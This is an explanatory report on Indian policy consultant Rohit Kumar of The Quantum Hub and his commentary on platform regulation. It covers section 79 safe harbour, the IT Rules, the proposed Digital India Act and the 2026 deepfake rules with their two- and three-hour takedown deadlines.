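# Rohit Kumar of The Quantum Hub on AI regulation in India

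## Rohit Kumar, his firm and the Indian law he comments on

Rohit Kumar is an Indian public-policy consultant who writes and comments in the press on how India should regulate online platforms, artificial intelligence and personal data. He is a founding partner of The Quantum Hub (TQH), a research and advocacy firm that opened in New Delhi in 2017. Much of his commentary on AI concerns the online services that carry its output. He discusses whether a social network should be held responsible for a deepfake (a realistic computer-made video, image or recording) that a user uploads, how quickly the network must remove it, and whether a small service should have the same duties as a very large one. The starting point in Indian law is section 79 of the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act), which determines when an online service is liable for other people's posts.

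Kumar is a graduate of IIT Bombay, one of India's leading engineering institutes, and of the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy, according to *Rohit Kumar*, an author biography on the India Development Review (IDR) website. Kumar worked for a few years at PRS Legislative Research, a New Delhi non-profit that briefs members of parliament on bills, and was head of policy and research for Baijayant "Jay" Panda, a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house. Both jobs involve reading draft laws and explaining them to the people who vote on them. Since neither is in computer science or legal practice, it makes sense to read Kumar as a specialist in how rules are made and what they cost to follow, more than as an authority on what a detection tool can do.

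Besides TQH, Kumar co-founded Young Leaders for Active Citizenship (YLAC), which trains people in public policy and civic participation. TQH calls YLAC its "policy learning arm" and works through it to help government ministries and the offices of national and state legislators research bills and policies.

### The Quantum Hub and its clients

TQH sells research and advocacy. It studies what a policy would do, then tries to persuade officials and the public about it. IDR's *The Quantum Hub Consulting* describes a firm that serves development organisations, businesses and policymakers, and helps clients from first stating a position through to planning communications and advocacy. Nyaaya's *The Quantum Hub*, an entry on an Indian legal-information website, also describes a consulting firm with private and public clients.

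*Manager, Public Policy*, a job advertisement The Quantum Hub posted in May 2025, gives the most informative account of who those clients are. In it, the firm says it leads "policy assignments for several tech majors" and lists intermediary liability, AI regulation, data protection and digital competition among the issues it works on extensively. It also says it collaborates with industry bodies, including NASSCOM, which represents India's software and IT-services companies, and IAMAI, the Internet and Mobile Association of India. On women's empowerment, it works with the World Bank, UN Women and the Gates Foundation. The assignments for tech companies are client work and presumably paid, but the work with industry bodies and these other organisations may or may not involve a fee.

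TQH did not name any of the tech majors, so readers cannot check a particular comment of Kumar's against a particular client's interests. Press reports do not necessarily mention that TQH works for technology companies. TechCrunch's *India orders social media platforms to take down deepfakes faster* (February 2026), which quotes Kumar, describes TQH only as a policy consulting firm.

An undated TQH job notice on Your Legal Career Coach, a recruitment site for lawyers, lists "writing opinion pieces" to spread policy solutions among analysts' duties, along with work with the media and civil-society groups. The notice also mentions in-house projects that build the firm's reputation. An article by a TQH partner could come from either kind of work or from neither, and there is no evidence that a client commissioned anything published under Kumar's name.

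Large platforms save money when deadlines are longer and duties narrower, and they benefit greatly from a secure safe harbour. If the "tech majors" include such platforms, which seems likely given the issues TQH lists, Kumar has a commercial reason to favour positions they would like. That is a good reason to check his factual claims, especially about the burden of compliance, against people who have no such clients, though it does not make the claims false. TechCrunch's report also quotes the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, which criticised the same removal deadlines much more harshly than Kumar did.

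The firm also has some reason to stay on good terms with the officials who write the rules, because it assists ministries and sells its clients help in engaging with government. If Kumar sounds moderate about a new regulation, commercial interest could explain that as well as it could explain his criticism. Neither explanation is easy to support without the client list, and his arguments have to be judged on their merits.

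Kumar's colleague Deepro Guha also works on these questions. Guha's contributor page at Tech Policy Press describes a former litigator, now an associate director of TQH, who has led the firm's research and advocacy on intermediary regulation, online gaming and digital competition. A submission from TQH to a ministry is the firm's position, and it would be a mistake to quote it as Kumar's.

### Intermediaries and safe harbour

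Under the IT Act, an intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on someone else's behalf, or who provides a service with respect to that record. The Act's examples include telecom companies, internet providers, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces, payment sites and cyber cafés. Mondaq's *From safe harbour to command-and-control* stresses how broad the definition is. Section 79 applies to both YouTube and a neighbourhood cyber café because they are both intermediaries.

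The definition dates from a time when the internet was much smaller. DeepStrat (2023), a report by a New Delhi consultancy on how to classify intermediaries, notes that when India passed the Act, a connection of 9.6 kilobits per second cost 15,000 rupees. Intermediaries now operate at every layer of the network, with different technologies and ways of making money, and DeepStrat argues that the law should classify them accordingly. This argument is part of the debate over the Digital India Act, which India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) proposed as a replacement for the IT Act.

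Safe harbour is the protection section 79 gives an intermediary from liability for what its users post. The arrest of Avnish Bajaj, head of the auction site Baazee.com, shows why services wanted it. Delhi police arrested him in December 2004 after a user listed an obscene video clip for sale on the site. Bajaj had neither made nor posted the clip. Parliament rewrote section 79 in 2008, and the present version protects an intermediary on two conditions.

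The first condition concerns the intermediary's role. The intermediary must either merely provide access to a system that carries other people's information, or it must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or choose or change what it contains. This description fits a telephone line better than a feed that picks what each user sees next, and the fit has worsened as platforms rank and recommend more. The second condition is due diligence, which means taking the care that the government prescribes in rules. A ministry can therefore change what safe harbour requires without going back to Parliament.

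An intermediary that meets both conditions still loses its protection over a particular piece of content if it conspired in the unlawful act, or aided or induced it. It also loses that protection if it gains "actual knowledge" of the unlawful content, or the government notifies it, and it then fails to remove the content promptly.

Safe harbour depends partly on what counts as a company's knowledge of unlawful content. The Supreme Court ruled on this in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* in 2015. Bar and Bench's *Safe harbour exemptions available to intermediaries* summarises the ruling as requiring that knowledge reach the intermediary through a court order. The court also kept the government's power to notify intermediaries, but limited both routes to the grounds on which India's constitution allows limits on speech, such as public order, defamation and decency. A private complaint therefore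 does not by itself end safe harbour. If it did, a platform would have to judge the legal merit of every complaint it received, and the easiest course would be to delete whatever anyone objected to. Bar and Bench adds that the Delhi High Court extended the protection to criminal proceedings in a case about the marketplace Flipkart.

The government has been less content with this arrangement than the platforms have. Bar and Bench reports its view that social media companies should not get a "free pass" under the name of safe harbour. The complaint has some merit, because a victim who must first obtain a court order may wait weeks while a post spreads, and the platform earns advertising money in the meantime. The counterargument is that a company facing liability for millions of posts it has not read will remove lawful speech along with the unlawful. Most disputes over Indian platform rules,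 including the ones Kumar has joined, are about how to balance the harm from slow removal against the loss of lawful speech.

A platform that loses its safe harbour under Section 79 can still win in court. Like any other defendant, it is liable only if a claimant or prosecutor shows that it committed a wrong under some other law, such as the law of defamation or obscenity. The exposure is still serious for a company with hundreds of millions of users, because some of their posts will always give somebody grounds to sue.

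### What the 2021 IT Rules added

In February 2021 MeitY issued the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules (the IT Rules), which set out the due diligence that section 79 requires. They replaced a shorter set from 2011. Every intermediary had to publish its terms of use, tell users what they may not post, and name a grievance officer to receive complaints. Intermediaries originally had 24 hours to acknowledge a complaint and 15 days to resolve it, according to Videomaker's *The Indian government is making social media platforms take down deepfakes*. They had 24 hours to act when the person shown complained about intimate images or impersonation, which already covered "artificially morphed images" of a person.

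Orders from the authorities had a separate deadline. MeitY cut the time a platform has to take content down from 36 hours to three, Hairsine (2026) reports in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*. The period starts when the platform receives a government or court notification, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Slashes Social Media Takedown Window to Three Hours*.

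The 2021 rules also created an upper tier. A social media service with more than five million registered users in India became a "significant social media intermediary", with these further duties:

- It had to appoint a chief compliance officer living in India, who can face legal proceedings personally if the company fails in its due diligence.
- It needed a contact person for the police, available at all hours, and a grievance officer living in India.
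- It had to publish a report every month on the complaints it received and what it did about them.
- It had to try to use automated tools to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and copies of material it had already removed under an order.
- If it was mainly a messaging service, it had to be able to identify the first sender of a message when a court or an authorised official ordered it to. WhatsApp challenged this duty in the Delhi High Court in May 2021, arguing that it would break end-to-end encryption.

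The tier has outlasted the original deadlines. Freshfields, the law firm, still addressed its advice on the February 2026 amendments to intermediaries and significant social media intermediaries as separate groups. Entry to the tier depends on the number of users, so a placid forum with six million users normally faces heavier duties than an abusive one with four million. The 2021 rules also let MeitY impose those duties on a smaller service that poses a material risk to public order or national security, so they already contained a limited form of risk-based regulation, applied at the ministry's discretion and only to those harms.

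An intermediary that breaks the rules forfeits safe harbour. In July 2021, MeitY told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had lost this protection because it had been slow to appoint the required officers. No particular post was at issue. On the ministry's reading, failing to fill a required position can expose a platform to claims over everything its users write. By August, after Twitter had filled the positions, the government told the court that the company was in compliance.

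Suppose a user of a large social network falsely accuses a named shopkeeper of selling poisoned milk. The user is liable for defamation from the moment of posting, but the network is not liable at that point because it did not write or choose the post.

On Tuesday the shopkeeper complains to the network. Under the 2021 rules the network must acknowledge the complaint within 24 hours and resolve it within 15 days, but it may decide that it cannot tell who is right and leave the post up. It would still have safe harbour, because a complaint is not "actual knowledge" in the Supreme Court's sense. If it had no grievance officer and ignored the complaint, it would breach its due diligence obligations and its safe harbour would be in doubt.

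The shopkeeper then goes to court, and at noon on Friday the network receives an order to remove the post by midnight on Saturday. If it complies, it keeps its protection under section 79, and the shopkeeper's claim remains one against the user. If it misses the deadline, the shopkeeper can sue the network as well, and the network must defend itself under defamation law without that protection. The user stays liable in both cases. Under the three-hour limit of 2026, the deadline would have been 3 p.m. on Friday.

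Platforms could at least find these duties in a published list. Mondaq's article contrasts this with a further MeitY draft of 30 March 2026. It argues that the draft would make the executive's directions themselves the standard platforms must meet.

### Kumar's articles and press comments

Kumar's published record on digital regulation is small. It includes:

- **June 2023, *The Hindu*.** "Laying the foundation for a future-ready digital India", an opinion article on the proposed Digital India Act. Two study sites for India's civil-service examination summarised it: PWOnlyIAS's *Laying the foundation for a future-ready digital India* (2023) on 27 June, and Insights on India's *Laying the foundation for a future-ready digital India* (2023) on 28 June, with *The Hindu* as its stated source.
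- **February 2026, TechCrunch.** A comment to the technology news site on the amended IT Rules, covering both their treatment of deepfakes and their shorter deadlines.

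## A risk-based Digital India Act

The Digital India Act was still a set of slides when Kumar and Kaushik Thanugonda wrote about it in *The Hindu* in June 2023. They argued that an online service's legal duties should depend on how much harm it could do, and that many services should have fewer duties than they had then.

### The ministry's outline

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and IT, presented MeitY's *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023) in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023. The slides give the reasons for replacing the IT Act. In 2000 India had 5.5 million internet users and, in the ministry's view, one type of intermediary. By 2023 it had 850 million users and many types, including online shops, search engines, games, streaming services, advertising technology and AI. The ministry wanted separate rules for each type.

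It also asked, on the same slide, whether there should be safe harbour "at all". Chandrasekhar seemed to doubt that there should. Lokmat Times' *Centre relooks at 'safe harbour' provision for internet intermediaries in digital era* (2023) quotes the minister as saying that the protection was based on platforms having "absolutely no power or control" over what users create, and asking whether it was still needed. The Hindu reported that the government was reconsidering the principle. Law firm Khaitan & Co's *The Digital India Act* (2023) predicted that safe harbour would survive, provided each kind of intermediary kept meeting its own obligations.

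The slides already called for "periodic risk assessments by digital entities". Kumar and Thanugonda added the idea that the assessment should determine which duties a service has.

### Sorting services by risk

Kumar and Thanugonda objected first to how widely the existing duties applied. The IT Rules had separate categories for social media services, very large social media services and online gaming. But many demanding duties applied to almost everyone, according to the summary of the article by Insights on India. Internet providers, websites, online shops and cloud services all had 72 hours to answer a request from law enforcement or resolve a request to take content down. (The 72-hour limit for takedown complaints was then quite new. MeitY had introduced it in October 2022, replacing the original 15 days for most such complaints.)

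The social media category is broad enough to include video calls, matrimonial sites, email and the comment section under a news story. It fits some products badly, such as the article's examples of Microsoft Teams and the customer-management software of Zoho, an Indian company. Businesses buy licences for these products, so the user base is closed and a rumour is unlikely to go viral. The authors argue that treating such products like a public social network raises their costs and legal exposure and does little to make anyone safer.

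This seems right about the risk, but the burden is harder to judge because Insights on India gives no estimate. A service that gets few takedown requests presumably spends little answering them. Its larger problem would be losing safe harbour over a missed deadline or an unfilled post.

The proposal would first exempt micro and small enterprises from major obligations, along with "conduit" and "caching" services, which only carry data or hold temporary copies of it. It would then separate communication services, where users interact with each other, from other intermediaries such as search engines and marketplaces. These other intermediaries would have lighter duties, though they might still have to label advertisements, help the police, name someone to handle complaints and remove problematic posts reasonably quickly.

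Communication services could be required to assess their own risk, based on how many active users they have, how likely harm is and how easily harmful content could go viral. The results would put each service in one of a few categories. The largest would have special obligations, including appointing officers based in India, which the IT Rules already required of big social networks. They would also have to set up an in-house appeals body that included independent outsiders, to give users more confidence in how the company handles complaints. At the time, users who disagreed with a platform's decision could appeal to committees that the government had appointed in January 2023. A trusted in-house body might have settled many of those cases before officials became involved.

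The article's example of a very large service is Twitter, a slightly odd choice. According to government figures from February 2021, Twitter had 17.5 million users in India and WhatsApp had 530 million. If Twitter belongs in the top category, it is probably because its posts are public and spread quickly, so the number of users cannot be the only test.

Kumar and Thanugonda drew on two foreign models. The European Union's Digital Services Act has tiers for hosting services, online platforms and "very large online platforms", with more duties at each level. Australia has eight classes of service, and industry drafts the codes for them. The European law classifies platforms as "very large" if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and only then requires them to assess their risks. Kumar and Thanugonda would instead use a risk assessment to decide a platform's category. That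 could match duties to risks more closely, but it would also give companies a reason to understate their risks. The EU requires its largest platforms to pay for independent audits, and an Indian law would need a similar safeguard.

#### Circuit breakers

The article also suggests considering "circuit breakers" to slow the spread of content. The term comes from stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. On a social network, a circuit breaker might stop recommending a post, or limit how often people can share it, once it spreads faster than a set rate, so that moderators have time to look at it.

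WhatsApp has tried something close to this. In 2018, after rumours on the service led to mob killings in India, it limited users there to forwarding a message to five chats at once. In April 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that people had already forwarded many times, and later reported a 70% drop in the forwarding of such messages. This suggests that a small obstacle can greatly reduce spread, though the figure is the company's own and doesn't measure how much harm the messages did.

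A circuit breaker has an advantage over a duty to remove falsehoods because nobody has to decide in advance whether a post is true. But it would slow a flood warning as much as a rumour unless official sources were exempt, and then the government's posts would travel faster than its critics' posts.

### An illustration with three services

Three hypothetical services, with invented numbers, show how the proposal would work. The first is a forum for amateur mechanics with 40,000 active users, run by a six-person company. The second is a social network with 200 million active users and a feed full of strangers' posts. The third is a marketplace with 100 million shoppers, where sellers list goods and buyers leave reviews.

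The forum is a small enterprise, so it has no major duties and is not assessed for risk. The social network is a communication service with a huge audience and easy sharing, so it is in the top category and needs India-based officers and an appeals body. The marketplace has half as many users as the network, but it has only the lighter duties because people use it to buy things.

Suppose a large media group buys the forum, and some members have started posting the home addresses of women they dislike. The forum is no longer a small enterprise, so it has to assess its risk. On a scale of 1 to 5, it might score 1 for users, 5 for harm and 1 for virality, an average of 2.3. It would be exempt from special duties if the law applied them only to services that average 3 or more, but would have the same duties as the social network if a single score of 5 were enough. Insights on India's summary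 lists the factors but not their weights, which would decide cases like this one.

The exemption for small firms has a similar problem. Indian law defines a small enterprise by its investment and turnover, and in 2023 the turnover limit was 500 million rupees. A free app can gain millions of users well before it earns that much.

Marketplaces also expose a weakness in the proposal, because a single listing for counterfeit medicine can cause harm without going viral. In 2004, Delhi police arrested the head of Baazee.com, a marketplace, over a user's listing. Other laws, including those on consumer protection, deal with some of these dangers. Many marketplaces also let buyers and sellers chat or broadcast live video, and a law would have to define when that makes them communication services.

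### The competing schemes

MeitY's idea was to have separate rules for each type of product. Kumar and Thanugonda accepted that such detailed classes could improve accountability and safety, but they doubted the classes would last, because products change faster than statutes. A few broad categories would need less revision.

*Themes for DIA*, by the consultancy DeepStrat, recommends classifying intermediaries first by technical function, meaning the layer of the internet where they operate, and then by the nature of their service. A regulator can check technical function fairly easily, and an internet provider cannot credibly deny being one. But function alone would not separate Teams from a public social network, since both host messages that users write. DeepStrat seems to recognise this, because it adds risk assessment and network effects (the way a service becomes more useful, and harder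 to leave, as more people join) to its criteria. Kumar and Thanugonda also use function when they exempt conduits and caches. The two schemes therefore overlap, and differ mainly in how much weight they give to risk.

Abolishing safe harbour would be a much bigger change. Chandrasekhar made the best argument for it, which is that a company that chooses what hundreds of millions of people see has some control over it and could reasonably answer for the results. But many intermediaries make no such choices, and those that do would have strong reasons to delete anything doubtful. LiveLaw's *Safe Harbour Exemptions Available To Intermediaries* argues that some intermediaries could not function without the protection, and that removing it by default would be especially harsh on e-commerce. Kumar and Thanugonda's plan changes the duties that come with safe harbour, and nothing in the summary of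 their article suggests ending it.

The opposite approach gives every intermediary full protection with few conditions, as the United States largely does. This costs new companies little and leaves officials little to decide, but the victim of a false or intimate post has little recourse except against the person who posted it, who may be anonymous. A risk-based law is a better compromise if it eases the duties on services like Teams and keeps real duties on the networks where such posts spread.

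Another option is to require little beyond disclosure. The IT Rules already make big social networks publish monthly reports, and MeitY's slides cite company figures of this kind, such as the 9.72 million Indian WhatsApp accounts banned in one quarter of 2022. The ministry commented, "that's not enough". The number of bans does not show how much abuse remained, or how many of the bans were mistakes. Better disclosure, such as how many people saw a post before its removal, would help users and researchers, and a risk assessment would need the same data. Disclosure therefore works better as part of Kumar and Thanugonda's scheme than as a substitute for it.

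Business software companies and online shops would gain from the proposal, while the largest social networks would keep heavy obligations and take on new ones. That makes it hard to read the article as a simple defence of big platforms, though a firm whose clients sell business software or run online shops would have reason to like the proposal.

### Who decides what counts as risk

Kumar and Thanugonda wrote that somebody would have to define the metrics and thresholds and review them periodically, in consultation with industry. In Insights on India's summary, industry is the only group they name. Users, victims of online abuse and civil-liberties groups also have a stake in where the thresholds are set, and companies will push for high ones.

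The decisions would probably have fallen to MeitY. It wanted an "evolvable" law, with principles in the Act and details in rules that it could change quickly. That would have helped keep thresholds up to date, but also let a minister move a service into a more heavily regulated category without a vote in Parliament. The Leaflet's *Digital India Bill promises much, but concerns of executive overreach remain* raised this kind of worry about the bill in 2023.

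Some of the measurements leave little room for abuse. An auditor can count active users and estimate virality from how often people share posts, or how many views come from outside an author's followers. Measuring harm leaves more room. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*, when MeitY issued the 2021 rules, it cited concerns that ranged from child sexual abuse material to fake news and "misuse of social media". Child sexual abuse material has a fairly clear legal definition, but "misuse of social media" could mean almost anything, including criticism of the government.

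Later events make this concern more serious. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) says each amendment to the IT Rules since 2021 has given the authorities more control over online content, and that they have used the rules against dissent. In August 2026, an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might introduce a rule requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk legal action (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). Under such a rule, MeitY could publish a guideline that changes how services must calculate their risk.

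Risk can be measured without giving the ministry wide discretion, but only if the law defines harm. Parliament could list specific harms in the Act and have an independent regulator classify services, with companies and users able to challenge its decisions in court. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has a comparable role in approving industry codes. However, a fixed list would miss new harms until Parliament updated it. The 2021 threshold of five million users is crude, but everyone can see when a service has crossed it. A finer measure of risk requires more judgement, and Kumar and Thanugonda should have said more about who would exercise it.

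### What became of the bill

The government was expected to publish a draft in the first week of June 2023, The Leaflet reported, but the month passed without one. In December, Chandrasekhar said the Act was unlikely before the 2024 general election because there was too little time for consultation, according to Rediff Money's *Digital India Act Delay* (2023). The government won re-election and confirmed that it still planned to proceed, as Index on Censorship's *Looking forward challenges facing online speech regulation in India* (2024) noted.

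Its enthusiasm then faded. In January 2025 S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, told Grover (2025, *Will not rush in bringing Digital India Act*) that the existing framework for AI and intermediaries was satisfactory for now. Mandal and Rishikaa's legal guide, *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, said that no draft had yet circulated. By December the Act was stalled, according to Singh (2025, *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*). Meanwhile, the old Act stayed in force, and MeitY kept adding stricter duties under it by amending the IT Rules.

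Interest in a new law returned in 2026. In June the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI needed new legislation because the IT Act dated from a very different time, according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026). IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) suggested that the legislation might become part of a wider revision of the IT Act.

In November the government was considering ending "blanket protection" for social media and making platforms liable for content that their algorithms promote, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). The change would apply to platforms that use algorithms to rank, recommend or suppress content, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*. Liability would therefore depend on what a service's software does, not on its size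 or record of harm. Read literally, the change could remove safe harbour from a small forum that sorts posts by votes. A circuit breaker might also count as suppressing content, so the law would need an exception to let platforms use one without risking their safe harbour. The plan was at an early stage and needed Parliament's approval.

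## Deepfakes and deadlines for removing content

With the Digital India Act stalled, MeitY regulated deepfakes by amending the IT Rules instead. It published a draft in October 2025 and the final amendments on 10 February 2026. The next day, Padmanabhan (2026) quoted Kumar alongside a technology lawyer and a compliance officer in *New deepfake rules tighten platform liability*, an article in the magazine Business Today.

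Kumar called the amendments "a more calibrated approach to regulating AI-generated deepfakes" because the government had narrowed the definition of synthetically generated information, eased "overly prescriptive labelling requirements", and exempted legitimate uses such as accessibility. He thought it had answered the industry's main concerns while making clear that it meant to hold platforms more accountable. He was less happy with the new takedown deadlines of two to three hours, which he said "will materially raise compliance burdens and merit close scrutiny", particularly because a platform that misses them can lose safe harbour.

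Kumar's phrase "more calibrated" was a comparison with the October draft, so he was mainly praising what MeitY had taken out. The deadlines for removing content are a separate matter and apply to all unlawful content, whether or not a computer made it.

### From the draft to the final rules

The draft covered any information created or altered with a computer so that it reasonably appeared authentic. Read literally, that included a holiday photo with a brightened sky and a business letter written by a chatbot. The final definition covers only audio and visual material that appears real and shows a person or event in a way that people are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event" (SCC Online, 2026). ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026) describes this as narrowing the duties to content likely to mislead users.

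Three kinds of work are exempt even if the result looks real:

- Routine editing in good faith, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction or compression, if it does not materially distort the meaning.
- Good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, and teaching or research material, if it does not produce a false record.
- Tools used only to improve accessibility, translation or searchability, if they do not alter any material part of the original.

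These exemptions settle most everyday cases. Adding Tamil subtitles to a speech is clearly exempt, but dubbing it into Tamil with a clone of the speaker's voice probably isn't, because that generates new audio.

The definition does not cover text, as Mondaq notes. But the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, listed synthetic text among the threats that concerned the government when he described the amendments to the Lok Sabha in August 2026, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

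The draft would also have required a label to cover at least 10% of an image or video, or to be audible during the first 10% of a recording, which is six minutes of an hour-long podcast. The final rules require only a "prominent" label, according to *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026). Designers can now fit labels to the product, but a platform may not learn that its label is too faint until an official or a court objects.

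A company whose tools make synthetic content still has other demanding duties. It must embed permanent metadata or another record of the content's origin, including a unique identifier, where technically feasible, and must stop users from removing it. Probir Roy Chowdhury, the lawyer in Padmanabhan's report, questioned whether this persistent marker amounts to disproportionate surveillance of ordinary users. Alvin Antony, the compliance officer, said that the identifier points to the company's system, not a person, but that someone might still be able to link it to an account. The identifier will also miss many of the people it is meant to catch, because anyone can play a video on one device and film the screen with another.

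Large social networks must ask users before publication whether their content is synthetic, take reasonable technical steps to check the answer, and label synthetic content. Honest users will mostly answer correctly, but a person spreading a malicious deepfake will say no, and the network then depends on detection software. A network that knowingly lets unlawful synthetic content through has failed in its due diligence. Toolmakers must also try to prevent users from generating some kinds of content, including intimate images made without consent, false documents and deceptive depictions of real people.

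Kumar's phrase "more calibrated" therefore fairly describes the definition, the exemptions and the labels, but it fits the duties to verify and prevent less well. Roy Chowdhury saw those duties as a move from waiting for complaints towards policing content in advance.

### Two hours and three hours

The October draft had not proposed shorter deadlines. Supreme Court Observer's *Tick, tock, takedown* calls them the key change in the final version.

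| What the platform receives | Old limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order from a court or the authorities | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about intimate images, nudity or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Other urgent complaint | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Companies had ten days to prepare for the rules. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology was still correcting a citation in the text six days after they took effect, according to its *Corrigenda* (2026).

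Kumar called the two- and three-hour windows "grievance timelines", which is slightly imprecise because only the two-hour limit applies to grievances, meaning complaints from users. The three-hour limit applies to official orders, which platforms have much less freedom to disagree with.

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the change, a bus driver films a state minister taking a bundle of cash and posts the clip, which has a few seconds of speech in Marathi. The video is genuine, but the police claim in a notice to the platform that it is a deepfake and order its removal.

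- **Friday, 10 p.m.** The notice arrives.
- **11 p.m.** A moderator opens it, but nobody on the night shift speaks Marathi.
- **Midnight.** Detection software gives an unclear result because repeated sharing has degraded the file. The platform messages the driver, who is asleep.
- **Saturday, 1 a.m.** The new deadline expires. The platform has no evidence that the police are wrong, so it takes the video down.
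- **8 a.m.** The driver wakes up and sends the original file from the phone.
- **Sunday, 10 a.m.** The old deadline would have expired.

Under the old rules, the platform would have had 26 hours left when the original file arrived. It could have sent the evidence to the police and asked them to withdraw the notice, or gone to court, but it could not safely have ignored the notice. If the minister had instead complained directly about impersonation, the deadline would have been midnight on Friday under the new rules and 10 p.m. on Saturday under the old ones, so the driver's evidence would again have arrived in time only under the old rules.

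Platforms already had reason to delete doubtful posts under the earlier 36-hour limit, but the extra time made it easier to check whether a video was genuine.

The circuit breakers that Kumar and Thanugonda suggested in 2023 would suit this case. The platform could stop recommending the clip at 10 p.m. and decide about removal in the morning. The amended rules don't allow this, because an order requires the platform to remove the content or disable access to it. Kumar does not appear to have commented publicly on deepfakes before February 2026. The closest he seems to have come was raising concerns about virality in the 2023 article.

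### Victims' need for speed and the risk to lawful speech

According to Singh, officials say 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral. A video that gets 10,000 views an hour has 30,000 after three hours and 360,000 after 36. This argument is very strong for fake or stolen intimate images, because a moderator can usually recognise one in seconds, every new viewer adds to the harm, and the public loses little if the platform occasionally makes a mistake. The amendments also help victims pursue the person responsible, because a platform must tell them who the violator is where the law requires it.

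Other governments have set short limits too. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a valid request from the victim. The European Union allows one hour, but only for terrorist content that an authority has ordered a service to remove. India's three-hour limit is unusually broad because it applies to content that is illegal under any Indian law, and to small services as well as large ones.

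Impersonation is harder to judge than nudity because satirists also impersonate politicians. Roy Chowdhury pointed out that the difference between satire and malicious disinformation often depends on context and intent, which platforms cannot easily assess at scale. Antony thought a definition based on what viewers are "likely to" perceive as real could face a constitutional challenge for vagueness. A clearly labelled parody arguably deceives nobody, but satire is not among the listed exemptions, and moderators who have only two hours to act may be unwilling to rely on that argument.

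Critics also object to who can give the orders. Since 2023 the police and other federal and state agencies have been able to send notices about content that breaks any law, and since 2024 they have sent them through a government website called Sahyog. The driver in the example gets no hearing before the video is removed. Sinha (2026), in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*, contrasts the power to send these notices with the older power to block content under section 69A of the IT Act. The Supreme Court upheld section 69A in 2015 because it was limited to narrow grounds and came with safeguards, including written reasons and a chance for the affected speaker to be heard.

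The government can reply that notices must now give reasons and that one high court has upheld the rule behind them. But reasons are of limited use if nobody has time to examine them. According to government figures that Sinha cites, agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, or nearly 2,000 a day, and 82% of them came from state authorities.

Kumar agrees with the government that platforms should be more accountable for deepfakes, and he accepts its narrower definition as an improvement. Like the critics, he is uneasy about the deadlines, but his quoted comments are about problems for platforms, namely the cost of compliance and the threat to safe harbour. He did not mention satire, wrongful removal or the power of the police to issue notices. He asked for scrutiny of the deadlines but did not say that MeitY should withdraw them.

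His argument leads towards the free-speech one, because a platform that cannot afford to check a post will tend to delete it. In Padmanabhan's report, Roy Chowdhury rather than Kumar made the free-speech argument, warning of a "take-down-first, question-later atmosphere". Antony added that the burden would be heavier for small platforms and startups. Kumar reasoned similarly in 2023, when he and Thanugonda wanted to exempt small firms from major obligations.

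### Automated removal of copies

The largest dispute since February has been over the duty to find copies of removed material automatically, which Kumar's quoted comment does not mention. Big social networks previously only had to try to do this, but the amended Rule 4(4) makes it compulsory for "exactly identical" content. The rule also requires human oversight and periodic checks of the tools for accuracy and bias, according to *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026).

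Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the roughly 130-fold increase to automated detection of "100% identical copies", not to a rise in legal requests. If so, the figure is a poor measure of the effect of the three-hour deadline. It also doesn't show how many removals were mistakes. In Indonesia, Meta restricted 20.6 million items in the same period and said that over 20 million of them concerned alleged illegal gambling, but Vengattil and Kalra give no such breakdown for India.

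There is good evidence that platforms blocked or removed some lawful posts. The youth wing of the opposition Congress party says that Meta blocked a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute that shared only the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi. Instagram restricted the cartoonist Satish Acharya's account for several weeks, and took down the legal news site LiveLaw's videos about Supreme Court proceedings.

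The Youth Congress suspects that Meta's system treats Gandhi's name and picture as keywords. The system may instead match a photograph that once appeared in a removed post and block every other post that contains it, whatever the caption. This would fit Meta's account of identical copies but still suppress lawful speech. Outsiders cannot easily test either explanation. According to the petition, the notices to users mentioned an automated system and legal requirements but cited no court order or government direction. Surya (2026) reports in *Delimitation bill posts to book cover* that a freedom-of-information request about Sahyog notices also went unanswered.

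### The court cases

X, formerly Twitter, challenged Sahyog and the rule that lets agencies send takedown notices. A judge of the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case, and X appealed. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani brought similar challenges in the Bombay High Court. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed these cases and a related appeal while it considered the government's request that the court hear them all itself, according to The Tech Trace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime*.

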